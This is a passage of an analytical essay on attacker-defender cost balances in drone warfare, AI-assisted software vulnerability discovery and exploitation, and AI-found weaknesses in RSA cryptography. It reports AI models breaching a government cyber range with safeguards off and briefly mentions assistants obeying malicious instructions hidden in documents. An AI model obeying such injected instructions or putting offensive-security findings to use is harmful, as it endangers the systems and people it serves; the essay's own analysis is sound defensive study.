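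A cheap interceptor that can catch jets would restore the defender's advantage, even if it usually missed. At $5,000 per attempt, a success rate of 10 percent would cost $50,000 per kill, less than half the price of a Geran-5. The difficulty is making one that works in combat and then building thousands. Eight Ukrainian manufacturers said last winter that their interceptors were ready for jets, but combat showed that they weren't (Mukhina, 2026, *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*). One jet-powered interceptor entered service in August, yet in October an adviser to the former defence minister said that Ukraine still had no effective model in mass production. Ukraine also has to import jet engines, as Russia does.

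Even a drone that Ukraine shoots down can cost the country money, because shops, bridges and offices close whenever the air raid alarm sounds. Ukraine's economy minister claims that each hour businesses stop work during these alerts costs $45 million, about the price of 390 Geran-5 drones.

### Interceptor shortages in the Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, Iran fired missiles and Shahed drones at American bases and the Gulf states. By then Ukraine had been downing Shaheds with cheap interceptors for about a year, but the Gulf states and American forces still used Patriot missiles against many of the drones.

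The defenders used interceptors heavily from the start. Zelensky said they fired over 800 Patriots in three days, more than Ukraine had received in four years (Livingstone 2026, *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*). At $3 million each, those interceptors cost at least $2.4 billion.

Hindustan Times' *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran’s Counterattack* reports that Iran fired 174 ballistic missiles and 689 drones at the United Arab Emirates over the same three days. None of the missiles hit the country, but 44 of the drones did. Stopping a ballistic missile usually takes two or three interceptors, so the missiles alone probably used up 350 to 520. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile expert at the University of Oslo, calculated that the country had ordered fewer than 1,000. American forces eased the strain by firing some of the interceptors, but they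 also had other countries to protect.

Running out of interceptors was a more immediate danger than their cost. In March a senior Gulf official complained to The Irish Times (*How shrinking weapons stockpiles could affect the Iran conflict*, 2026) that the Gulf states didn't have enough interceptors and that the United States had not yet delivered more. The Emirates and Qatar denied that their stocks were depleted, but the Emirates were also looking for new supplies, apparently at any price.

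The defenders adapted to the drones quickly. The US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors in eight days. At $15,000 each, they cost $195 million, the price of 65 Patriot missiles. The Army could buy them this quickly because Ukrainian forces had been using Merops against Shahed drones since June 2024.

The Patriots will take much longer to replace. In July analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 left, about a third of its pre-war stock (Stars and Stripes, 2026). They also estimated that it had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, down from 452. More recently, El Balad's *نيويورك تايمز* (2026) cited a New York Times report that American forces had used more than 1,500 Patriots and had fewer than 1,700 left. The two Patriot estimates may differ because the centre counted only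 the two most modern versions.

Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, puts production of the latest Patriot missile at about 650 a year, and the United States receives half of them. At that rate, the United States would need more than four years to replace 1,500. In July the Army signed a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, and the manufacturer plans to build 2,000 a year by 2030. But a missile ordered today takes three to five years to arrive, according to Mark Cancian, an analyst at the centre, in Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026). Park concludes that the obstacle is now time rather than money.

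Cost-exchange ratios are based on the assumption that a defender with enough money can buy another interceptor. When a replacement takes three years to arrive, each Patriot fired at a Shahed drone also leaves the defender one fewer for targets that only a Patriot can stop.

### Why ballistic missiles need expensive interceptors

A ballistic missile is such a target. A rocket throws it high above the ground, and it can come down at well over a kilometre per second. At one kilometre per second, it would cross the Sting's 25-kilometre range in 25 seconds. The Sting would travel about two kilometres in that time, so it would have to start almost in the missile's path and would have no time to correct its course.

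The interceptor therefore needs a powerful rocket motor, precise steering and radar that can track the missile from far away. Gulf News puts the price of the most advanced Patriot interceptor at about $4 million. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, plans one for about $2 million but doesn't expect to test it until 2028. That would still be about 400 times the price of a $5,000 drone interceptor.

Cheap interceptors help against ballistic missiles only by saving Patriot interceptors for that use. Ukraine has saved Patriots this way for years and still doesn't have enough. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) describes nightly Russian ballistic missile strikes on Ukraine, while the Iran war has drained American and Gulf stocks and some European countries are keeping their own. Russia can therefore respond to better drone defence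 by firing more ballistic missiles, as far as its budget and factories allow.

### How long recovery took

Ukraine needed about three years to regain a favourable cost ratio against ordinary Shaheds. Russia began using them in 2022, and Ukrainian interceptors started bringing down attack drones in 2025, as Gwara Media (2026) reports. Ukraine did not have enough interceptors and trained crews to protect most of the country until the spring of 2026.

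That success lasted only a few weeks before Russia changed weapons. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, had estimated that ordinary Shaheds would stop making sense for Russia once Ukraine intercepted 70 to 80 percent of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv’s cheap interceptors* (2026). In July Russia launched five times as many jet drones as in June. Ukraine could stop more Shaheds for less than Russia paid to build them, but Russia could switch to a different drone, which is why Nitze counted countermeasures among the opponent's costs.

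Ukraine took about five months from the July surge to reach an 80 percent interception rate against jets. Its recovery on cost is incomplete as long as it depends on fighters and scarce missiles. Neither Ukraine nor the Gulf states have recovered at all against ballistic missiles.

Many people have died because of the wait. The Kyiv Independent reports that 2026 has been the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since the first year of the invasion, and that 95 percent more died in October 2026 than in October 2025, according to the United Nations. Ballistic missiles caused some of these deaths, so slow adaptation to jets doesn't explain them all.

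Tabarrok is right that defenders adapt, and Ukraine did so far faster than the cities of Renaissance Italy. But Russia adapted too, and a quick recovery is of limited use to a defender when the attacker's next weapon arrives just as soon. Bastions protected cities for generations because attackers had no comparably cheap way to defeat them, while Ukraine's interceptors had about a year before jets arrived in large numbers.

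Russia's jet-drone attacks may grow in 2027. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reports Zelensky's claim that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons that year. If Russia spent it all on Geran-5s, it could buy about 100,000, nearly three times a year's output at August's rate of 3,000 jet drones a month.

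## Software security: when both sides use the same AI

Russia and Ukraine fight with different weapons, so a cheaper jet engine can help one more than the other. In software security, an attacker and a defender can rent the same AI model at the same price. If sharing inputs were enough to link the costs of attack and defence, both costs should fall together here.

The two sides need the model for different work. Both have to find a flaw, but an attacker then has to exploit it, while a defender has to write a fix and get it installed on every affected computer.

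| Step | Who needs it | What AI makes cheaper | What still waits on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Both | Reading code and testing suspicions | Checking reports and rejecting false ones |
| Exploiting it | Attackers, and defenders who want proof that a flaw matters | Most of the technical work | Negotiating with victims and collecting the money |
| Writing a fix | Defenders | Drafting and testing the new code | Reviewing the fix and releasing it |
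| Installing it everywhere | Defenders | Little so far | Deciding when a live system can safely change |

### Finding flaws and checking reports

Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which produced a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and several dozen other findings. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, calculate that each finding cost at most $417 to $833, if "several dozen" means 24 to 48. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of a finding has to include the failed runs.

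A finding is only a suspicion until someone confirms it. In a two-week search of the Firefox browser, another Anthropic model produced 112 reports, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. People therefore had to examine about five reports for each vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues call the study of such costs "bugonomics", and give the cost of an accepted fix as

(G + V + R + T) / (N × *s*).

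G is the cost of generating the reports, V is the cost of checking them, R is the cost of preparing the fixes, and T is the cost of reviewing and releasing the fixes. N is the number of reports, and *s* is the share that turn out to be real vulnerabilities.

Anthropic did not publish the cost of the Firefox search, so Pesoli and colleagues use a range of $5,000 to $20,000. They also assume that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check each of the 112 reports, at $100 to $250 an hour, which adds $5,600 to $56,000. At the top of both ranges, searching and checking cost $76,000, or about $3,450 per vulnerability. If the AI became ten times cheaper, the cost per vulnerability would fall only to about $2,640, because people would still have to check every report.

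An attacker who needs only one working flaw has less to check, and can confirm it by seeing whether the attack succeeds.

Pesoli and colleagues conclude that the most important factor for defenders is now how quickly they can check, review and release fixes. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a week, of which 20 describe real flaws, and its maintainers have time to examine 40. They will fix about 8 flaws a week and leave 12. A better search tool that sends them 200 reports would not help them fix more. If each report came with a working demonstration of the flaw, so that checking took half as long, they could fix 16.

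Mozilla shows that a well-staffed defender can handle many reports. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, and Mythos Preview found 271 bugs for one release of the browser. To do this, Mozilla connected the model to its existing systems for generating tests, removing duplicate reports and checking fixes. Many open-source projects have no such systems, and their maintainers review reports unpaid in the evenings. The companies that use their software could pay for this work, but Pesoli and colleagues say companies contribute unevenly.

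### Turning a flaw into an attack

Anthropic also spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn Firefox flaws into working attacks. Two succeeded, at about $2,000 each, but only in a test version with some security features removed. Firefox's other defences would have stopped both. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for an attack on Google's Chrome, but that attack had to work secretly and reliably on the browser people actually use. The gap between $2,000 and $3 million is mostly due to this difference between products, so it is weak evidence of how far AI has cut the price.

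Newer models are much better at this step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in tests on real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges and 39 percent of hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 and 17 percent, respectively. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a harder test of a complete attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It had separate sections for the office, administrators and researchers, and its computers ran software that automatically blocked some attacks. AISI planted no way in, gave the models no login details, and told each one only to take administrative control of the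 research section.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI reported that the first model to complete its previous, easier test, earlier in the year, succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

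Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a Windows feature that protects login details was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the outside, as they were meant to. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But the models might have been more effective with a human guide or a larger budget.

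The most important omission is that nobody was watching the network. A security team would have had 15 hours to notice the attack. But at these prices, an attacker might accept a low success rate. If real networks defeated 99 of every 100 attempts, and a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each success would cost about $16,800, a small sum for a gang that expected a ransom of $100,000.

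AISI measured the price of an attack but not the price of stopping it. A company could also pay $168 to have GPT-6.2 Astra attack its own network, then fix the weaknesses the model used. The next attacker might then find nothing, or might find a different way in for another $168. To estimate the balance between attack and defence, AISI would have to repeat the attack after each round of fixes and count the hours people spent making them.

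Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the newest models may already be able to break into some British companies' networks on their own. He expects freely downloadable ("open") models to reach similar skill during 2027, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open models are four to six months behind the leading ones. The lag was six to ten months in 2025, though AISI cautions that the smaller gap doesn't show whether open models will match the latest jumps in skill. Organisations can install an update within four months, but a hospital can't replace its old equipment that quickly.

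### Fixes that wait to be installed

Models can now write many fixes too. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61 percent of them, or about four-fifths of those they found. The contest did not measure how long users would take to install the patches.

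In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to update their websites after researchers using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that 70 percent of the world's websites depend on that language. One team can write such a fix, but the people who run each affected server have to make sure it is installed.

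Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC) that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons. An attacker can tell clearly when an exploit works, and automated tools work well with such clear feedback. A defender often can't tell whether a defence has worked, because a quiet network may be secure or may just not have been attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to the defender. A failed attack may only waste the attacker's time, while a faulty patch can cut off a company's staff from its network, so someone has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

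Rushed updates may have caused some of November's technology outages, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. If so, organisations install updates slowly partly because rushing is dangerous, and cheaper AI won't change that unless it also makes the updates safer.

Chismon's argument is stronger for installation than for the earlier steps. A defender looking for flaws also gets a clear sign of success, because a demonstration of a flaw either works or doesn't. Developers can look for flaws before their software goes live, and ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* notes that such testing carries little risk for the business. The NCSC already does something similar with government code, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that a pilot project using leading AI models found hundreds of potential flaws.

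In 2025, Andrew Lohn listed asymmetries, some favouring attackers and others defenders. Attackers have slow steps too, for example. One gang had automated its break-ins faster than its negotiations. When an American company tried to give in to its demands, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechRadar.

Chismon still recommends that defenders automate, starting with tasks in which AI advises a person and judging every other task by how much it could break and whether someone could undo it. By that test, some installation could become automatic, for instance on a laptop that can return to its previous version in minutes. A power station's control system would probably be the last to be automated.

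### Organisations that fall behind

Fast attacks are not new. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that the WannaCry worm spread without human help in 2017 and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier, but the worm could still spread because so many owners had not installed it.

Such waiting becomes more dangerous as attacks get faster, and the added danger varies by organisation. The table assumes that attackers used to need 30 days to study a fix and exploit the flaw it repairs, and now need one day.

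| Time an organisation takes to install the fix | Exposure when attackers need 30 days | Exposure when attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | None | None |
| 14 days | None | 13 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 59 days |

The organisation that takes two weeks to patch used to be completely safe from these attacks and no longer is. Murphy and Stone expect slow organisations to fall behind like this. According to their figures, only about a third of British businesses aimed to patch within two weeks. After AISI's test, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours.

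Faster installation helps only once a fix exists. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of 884 vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29 percent of them by the day their official descriptions were published. Even an organisation that installed every fix immediately would have been exposed to some of those early attacks. But by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year. A company that could predict which ones attackers would exploit could install those fixes within hours and test the rest at its usual pace.

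In 2025 the NCSC predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that don't. In its 2026 review, as techUK summarises it, the NCSC warns of a widening gap between organisations that use AI in their defence and those whose security is weak. A single verdict on whether AI favours attack or defence in software would hide this gap. The same model can make a browser maker safer and a local council less safe, because the browser maker can deliver a fix to its users within days while the council may need months to approve one.

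### Committing to a defence first

Organisations set up most of their defences before they know who will attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (October 2026) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first. It covers AI systems, such as an assistant that might obey malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads. The defender can spend money on finding weaknesses or on repairing them after a break-in.

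A company can deter attackers by removing intruders faster, even if attempts to break in are just as likely to succeed. Suppose an intruder gains $1,000 for each day inside a company's network, one attempt in ten succeeds, and the company takes 20 days to remove an intruder. The average attempt brings in $2,000, so it is worth making if it costs $1,500. If the company cuts the 20 days to 10, the average attempt brings in only $1,000, which is less than it costs, and the attacker stays away.

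If AI then cuts the cost of an attempt to $150, the company has to remove intruders within a day and a half to get the same effect. It has to speed up removal as fast as the attacker's cost falls, or lower the attacker's chance of success.

The paper also asks when finding and fixing weaknesses can eventually protect a system completely. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a chance *ε* of discovering any given attack that still works. If the defender repairs every discovery by the next round and never undoes an earlier repair, the chance that some attack still works after *t* rounds is at most

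N × (1 − *ε*)^*t*.

If each round of testing has a 5 percent chance of finding any given attack, a defender facing 1,000 possible attacks needs 225 rounds to have at least a 99 percent chance of stopping them all. With 10,000 attacks, the defender needs only 45 more rounds, but each round would probably require far more testing to keep the chance of finding each attack at 5 percent.

The result also depends on fixing flaws quickly, which many organisations fail to do. If the attack surface grows without limit, the defender can eventually stop every particular attack and still face a new one on any given day. The theorem is encouraging for a small, stable system whose owner can fix it quickly, but less so for a company that adds new software every month.

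### Attackers choose the cheapest way in

Finding software flaws more cheaply doesn't make every attack cheaper, because attackers have other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a stolen password or a bribed employee may cost less than a new exploit. Suppose a gang can break into a company for $1,000 with a stolen password or for $50,000 with a new flaw. If AI cuts the price of the flaw to $5,000, the gang still uses the password. If AI cuts it to $500, the gang switches to the flaw, and its cost falls by half even though the price of the flaw has fallen a hundredfold.

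Tabarrok's reasoning about oil buyers applies here too, except that the attacker now chooses the substitute. A defender who fixes every software flaw but neglects passwords therefore gains little. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

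Data on breaches suggest that attackers increasingly get in through software flaws. In the telecommunications company Verizon's 2025 report, 20 percent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that share rose to 31 percent in the next report, higher than the share that began with stolen login details.

The share of breaches that begin with a flaw can rise because those breaches increase or because others decrease. Suppose 20 out of 100 breaches began with a flaw. The share would reach 31 percent if those 20 rose to 36 and the other 80 stayed the same. It would also reach 31 percent if the 20 stayed the same and the other 80 fell to about 45, perhaps because more companies had adopted better logins. The share also depends on which breaches are counted. The security company Mandiant, which investigates a different set of breaches,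 put the share at 33 percent in its 2025 report, when Verizon's figure was 20 percent. That gap is larger than Verizon's rise over the following year.

Cheaper discovery of flaws could matter most for rarely used software. The cost of finding a flaw in a program doesn't depend much on how many people use it, but the reward does. If finding and exploiting a flaw costs $50,000 and each customer's system yields $100, a program is worth attacking only if it has more than 500 customers. If the cost falls to $500, any program with more than five customers is worth attacking. Programs with 6 to 500 customers were safe because attacking them wasn't profitable, and their makers may have only one or two developers to write a fix.

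A software maker could spend $500 to search its own code for flaws with the same AI that attackers use. Attackers' and defenders' search costs would then stay linked, as long as someone at the company ran the search and acted on the results. So far this is a prediction based on the cost figures, and the attacks reported in the autumn of 2026 were simpler.

### Record patching, then a rise in attacks

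On 22 September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. He gave no figures for either. Two months later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). By early December, according to TechRadar, security companies were struggling to keep up with requests for help.

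The autumn attacks mostly didn't test the patches defenders made over the summer, so they don't show that defenders lost the head start they had then. The NCSC found that attackers were using free security-testing tools, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes them as the result of years of neglect, such as weak passwords on systems that anyone could reach over the internet, a problem that software updates don't fix.

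The two reports also conflict less than they seem to. Victims take time to discover and report intrusions, so a rise that began in September might not have been visible by the 22nd.

British counts of serious incidents don't establish how attacks changed over a longer period. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* gives 204 nationally significant incidents for the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80 for the year to August 2026. But in the spring of 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the rate was still about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate the total would reach 80 in 20 weeks. The NCSC may have changed how it counts, so the lower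 figure doesn't show that the country became safer.

The autumn's events do show that cheaper attacks can cause more harm even when attackers gain no new abilities. The NCSC said that the tools gave a typical attacker only more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. This fits Murphy and Stone's argument well, because weak organisations had been relying on a shortage of attackers with time to spare. It supports Chismon's argument less directly, because the victims could have changed their passwords without AI, and their failure to do so doesn't show that defenders can't automate.

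The rise also does not show that defence became more expensive relative to attack. Suppose attempts increased tenfold and successful intrusions threefold. Each attempt would then be less than a third as likely to succeed as before. If attempts had only doubled, each would be 50 percent more likely to succeed. Telling these cases apart requires a count of failed attempts, which Slayton doubts anyone will obtain, and a record of what the defenders spent.

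## Encryption and disease: when the two sides need different resources

Attackers and defenders of software can rent the same AI, but in encryption and infectious disease the two sides need very different resources. Encrypting a file takes a fraction of a second of computing, while reading it without the key takes either an enormous amount of computing or a new mathematical idea. An attacker who wants to start an epidemic needs one pathogen that spreads by itself, while the defender needs laboratories, factories and time.

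### What a longer key costs each side

Suppose an attacker has no better method than trying every possible key. A secret key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key takes about 40 percent more computation to use, which the user hardly notices, but it multiplies the attacker's search by 2^128, a number with 39 digits.

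Cheaper computing makes little difference to an attacker who has to guess an encryption key by trying every possibility. Adding 24 bits to the key multiplies the number of possibilities by about 17 million, which more than cancels the ten-million-fold fall in the price of computing since the 1970s.

RSA, a 1977 system for encrypting messages and signing documents, gives the defender less security per bit of key than secret-key encryption does. An RSA user multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt or sign. An attacker who factors the product recovers the primes, and factoring is much faster than trying every key. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 74-bit secret key.

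Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes decrypting or signing take roughly eight times as long. The computer does twice as many multiplications, and each takes about four times as long because the numbers have twice as many digits.

The attacker's cost rises far more. The best published factoring method for ordinary computers is the general number field sieve, and the standard estimate of the steps it needs to factor a number *N* is

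exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

The formula gives 1.3 × 10^26 steps for a 1,024-bit number, where ln *N* is about 710, and 1.5 × 10^35 for a 2,048-bit number, where ln *N* is about 1,420. The larger number therefore takes 1.2 billion times as many steps. The formula omits a correction term, so it is better for comparing keys than for counting steps. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives 2^80 and 2^112 steps for the same two key sizes, a ratio of about 4 billion.

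On either estimate, the user's computation increases eightfold, while the attacker's increases at least a billionfold. None of the other contests so far favours the defender by nearly as much.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

In 2020 a French and American team factored an 829-bit number from a set of public RSA challenges. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), this took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core. The record stood until September 2026, when it was broken twice.

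Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number on 3 September. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the work at about 4,900 days on one graphics processor, worth $414,000 at the prices Lu used. The work was split across many processors, so the main computation took only about two weeks. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that Weis used idle graphics processors, so the marginal cost was probably well below the market price of the computing.

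Neither record needed new mathematics. Lu ran the number field sieve with existing free software, which Cognition's AI agents helped adapt to graphics processors. Lu estimates this made the longest stage of the work about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method.

Lu's bill gives a rough price for factoring larger keys. A 1,024-bit key is about 78 times as hard to factor as an 862-bit one by the formula, so it would cost about $32 million, which many governments could pay. A 2,048-bit key is about 90 billion times as hard and would cost $37 quadrillion, or several hundred years of the whole world's output. These figures assume that every part of the work grows at the same rate, though memory would probably become a problem first. Even if the $37 quadrillion figure is a million times too high, factoring one key would still cost $37 billion.

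Cheaper computing helps the defender here, even though attackers buy it too, because users can lengthen their keys. If computing became ten times cheaper, adding about 140 bits to a 2,048-bit key would make it as expensive to break as before. Signing with the longer key would take 22 percent more steps, but each step would cost a tenth as much, so the user would pay about an eighth of the old price for the same protection.

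An attacker can also spread costs over many keys. Ixbt.com's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes a method that AI agents at Google DeepMind found for factoring keys of the same length in batches. With this method, factoring each further 1,024-bit key costs about one-thirtieth as much as with earlier techniques. If that saving applied in full to the $32 million estimate, later keys would cost about $1 million each. Owners of 1,024-bit keys should already have replaced them, since current practice calls for at least 2,048 bits.

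### What a better method can do

The billion-fold gap depends on the number field sieve being close to the best possible method, which nobody has proved. *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* reports that better algorithms let a team factor a 795-bit number in 2019 with much less computing than earlier records and the usual improvement in chips had implied.

Mathematicians can prove that a factoring method finishes within a certain time, but this does not protect RSA's users, because another method might be faster. They would need a proof that no fast method exists. In November 2026 Google published a proposed proof, produced by its AI system Cogentic, of a faster guaranteed time for factoring. If the proof is correct, it improves on a guarantee from 1992, but Google has yet to release the files that would let others check it by computer. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode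 ter batido marca matemática* (2026) gives the proposed bound, which has the same form as the formula above but with 105 in place of 1.923. For a 2,048-bit key, the guaranteed time would be far longer than trying every possible factor would take. Even a correct proof would therefore matter only for theory and would not reduce the resources needed to break RSA.

In September 2026, researchers in San Diego and Nancy published a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key, which narrows the gap between the two sides without closing it. The attacker first needs temporary access to a service that signs any number it receives without padding, the fixed formatting that most systems add. The table gives the estimates that Tom's Hardware reports, alongside roughly how much computation signing takes with each key.

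| Key length in bits | Steps to factor the key | Steps to forge signatures | Cost of signing, relative to 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^80 | 2^65 | 1 |
| 2,048 | 2^112 | 2^90 | 8 |
| 3,072 | 2^128 | 2^105 | 27 |
| 4,096 | 2^144 | 2^119 | 64 |

Doubling a 1,024-bit key used to multiply the attacker's work by 4 billion, but against this attack it multiplies the work by 34 million. A user who wants the strength a 2,048-bit key used to have now needs about 3,600 bits. Signing then takes about five times as much computation, which is a significant but manageable increase.

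The researchers' attack on a 1,024-bit key took 1,380 core-years. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) compares this with 500,000 to 1 million core-years for factoring such a key. The team wrote its code by hand and used no graphics processors. One member, Nadia Heninger, thinks AI and better hardware would almost certainly reduce the computing time further.

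The conditions keep most users safe for now. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, stresses that the attack doesn't recover the private key and that people don't generally use RSA without padding. One exception is Privacy Pass, a system that lets people prove they have passed a check without revealing who they are. An attacker would have to request about 2^43 tokens, which Heninger compares to a day of traffic at the internet company Cloudflare. Padding may protect less than people thought. According to ixbt.com, the DeepMind agents found that it stops helping once an attacker controls about half of the data in the signed block.

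A method could also remove the gap altogether. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* discusses rumours that an AI laboratory had found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows only as a power of the key length. If the power were 10, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 1.3 × 10^33 steps, or 41 million years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second. RSA would still be secure, but doubling the key length would multiply the attacker's work by only 1,024.

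If the number of steps needed to break an RSA key grew as the cube of its length, a 2,048-bit key would take fewer than 9 billion steps to break, which a home computer could finish in seconds. Doubling the key length would multiply both the user's work and the attacker's by eight. No key length would make RSA secure, so users would have to abandon it.

### Replacing encryption that is already in use

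On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the affected systems and are withholding their methods.

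Because of that silence, outsiders cannot judge the size of the change. The weaknesses might resemble the forgery attack, which longer keys can offset, or they might be impossible to fix with any key length. The US National Security Agency's response suggests they are serious. It called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

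The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a family of systems that rely on different mathematics. In the mid-1990s the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, as Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) recounts. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough, but the threat prompted work on post-quantum systems and gave standards bodies a reason to prepare replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic say their findings don't affect the new US standards.

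The new systems cost little to use once they are in place, but the move to them is slow. The US standards agency plans to discourage the use of RSA from 2030 and forbid it from 2035, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the state of RSA. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving US federal systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their moves to take several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Both employ many engineers, whereas a hospital or a small bank has to wait for its suppliers, and someone has to find every device that still uses the old method.

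Replacement also comes too late for messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. If a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption, and its patients' records must stay secret for another 20, the old system must resist attack for 24 years.

The new systems rest on unproved assumptions too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also described a better attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

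The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is about the best time for AI to have become good at breaking codes. Engineers are choosing and installing new systems now, so they can avoid schemes found to be weak this year. The exception, Green says, is if AI might undermine all the hard mathematical problems that encryption relies on at once. The attack on HAWK supports his optimism because it came before anyone depended on the scheme. The December discoveries are less reassuring because they concern systems that people already use.

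### Vaccines: a fast design and a slow delivery

Developing a vaccine has some of the same problems as replacing RSA. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome appeared, so if AI had made the design instant, it would have saved only two days.

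AI might save more time elsewhere, for instance by picking designs that are less likely to fail in trials. But researchers still have to wait until enough volunteers have been exposed to the disease to show whether the vaccine works. Factories then have to fill hundreds of millions of vials, and nurses have to give the injections. These steps are the slow part of the defender's work in the earlier calculation.

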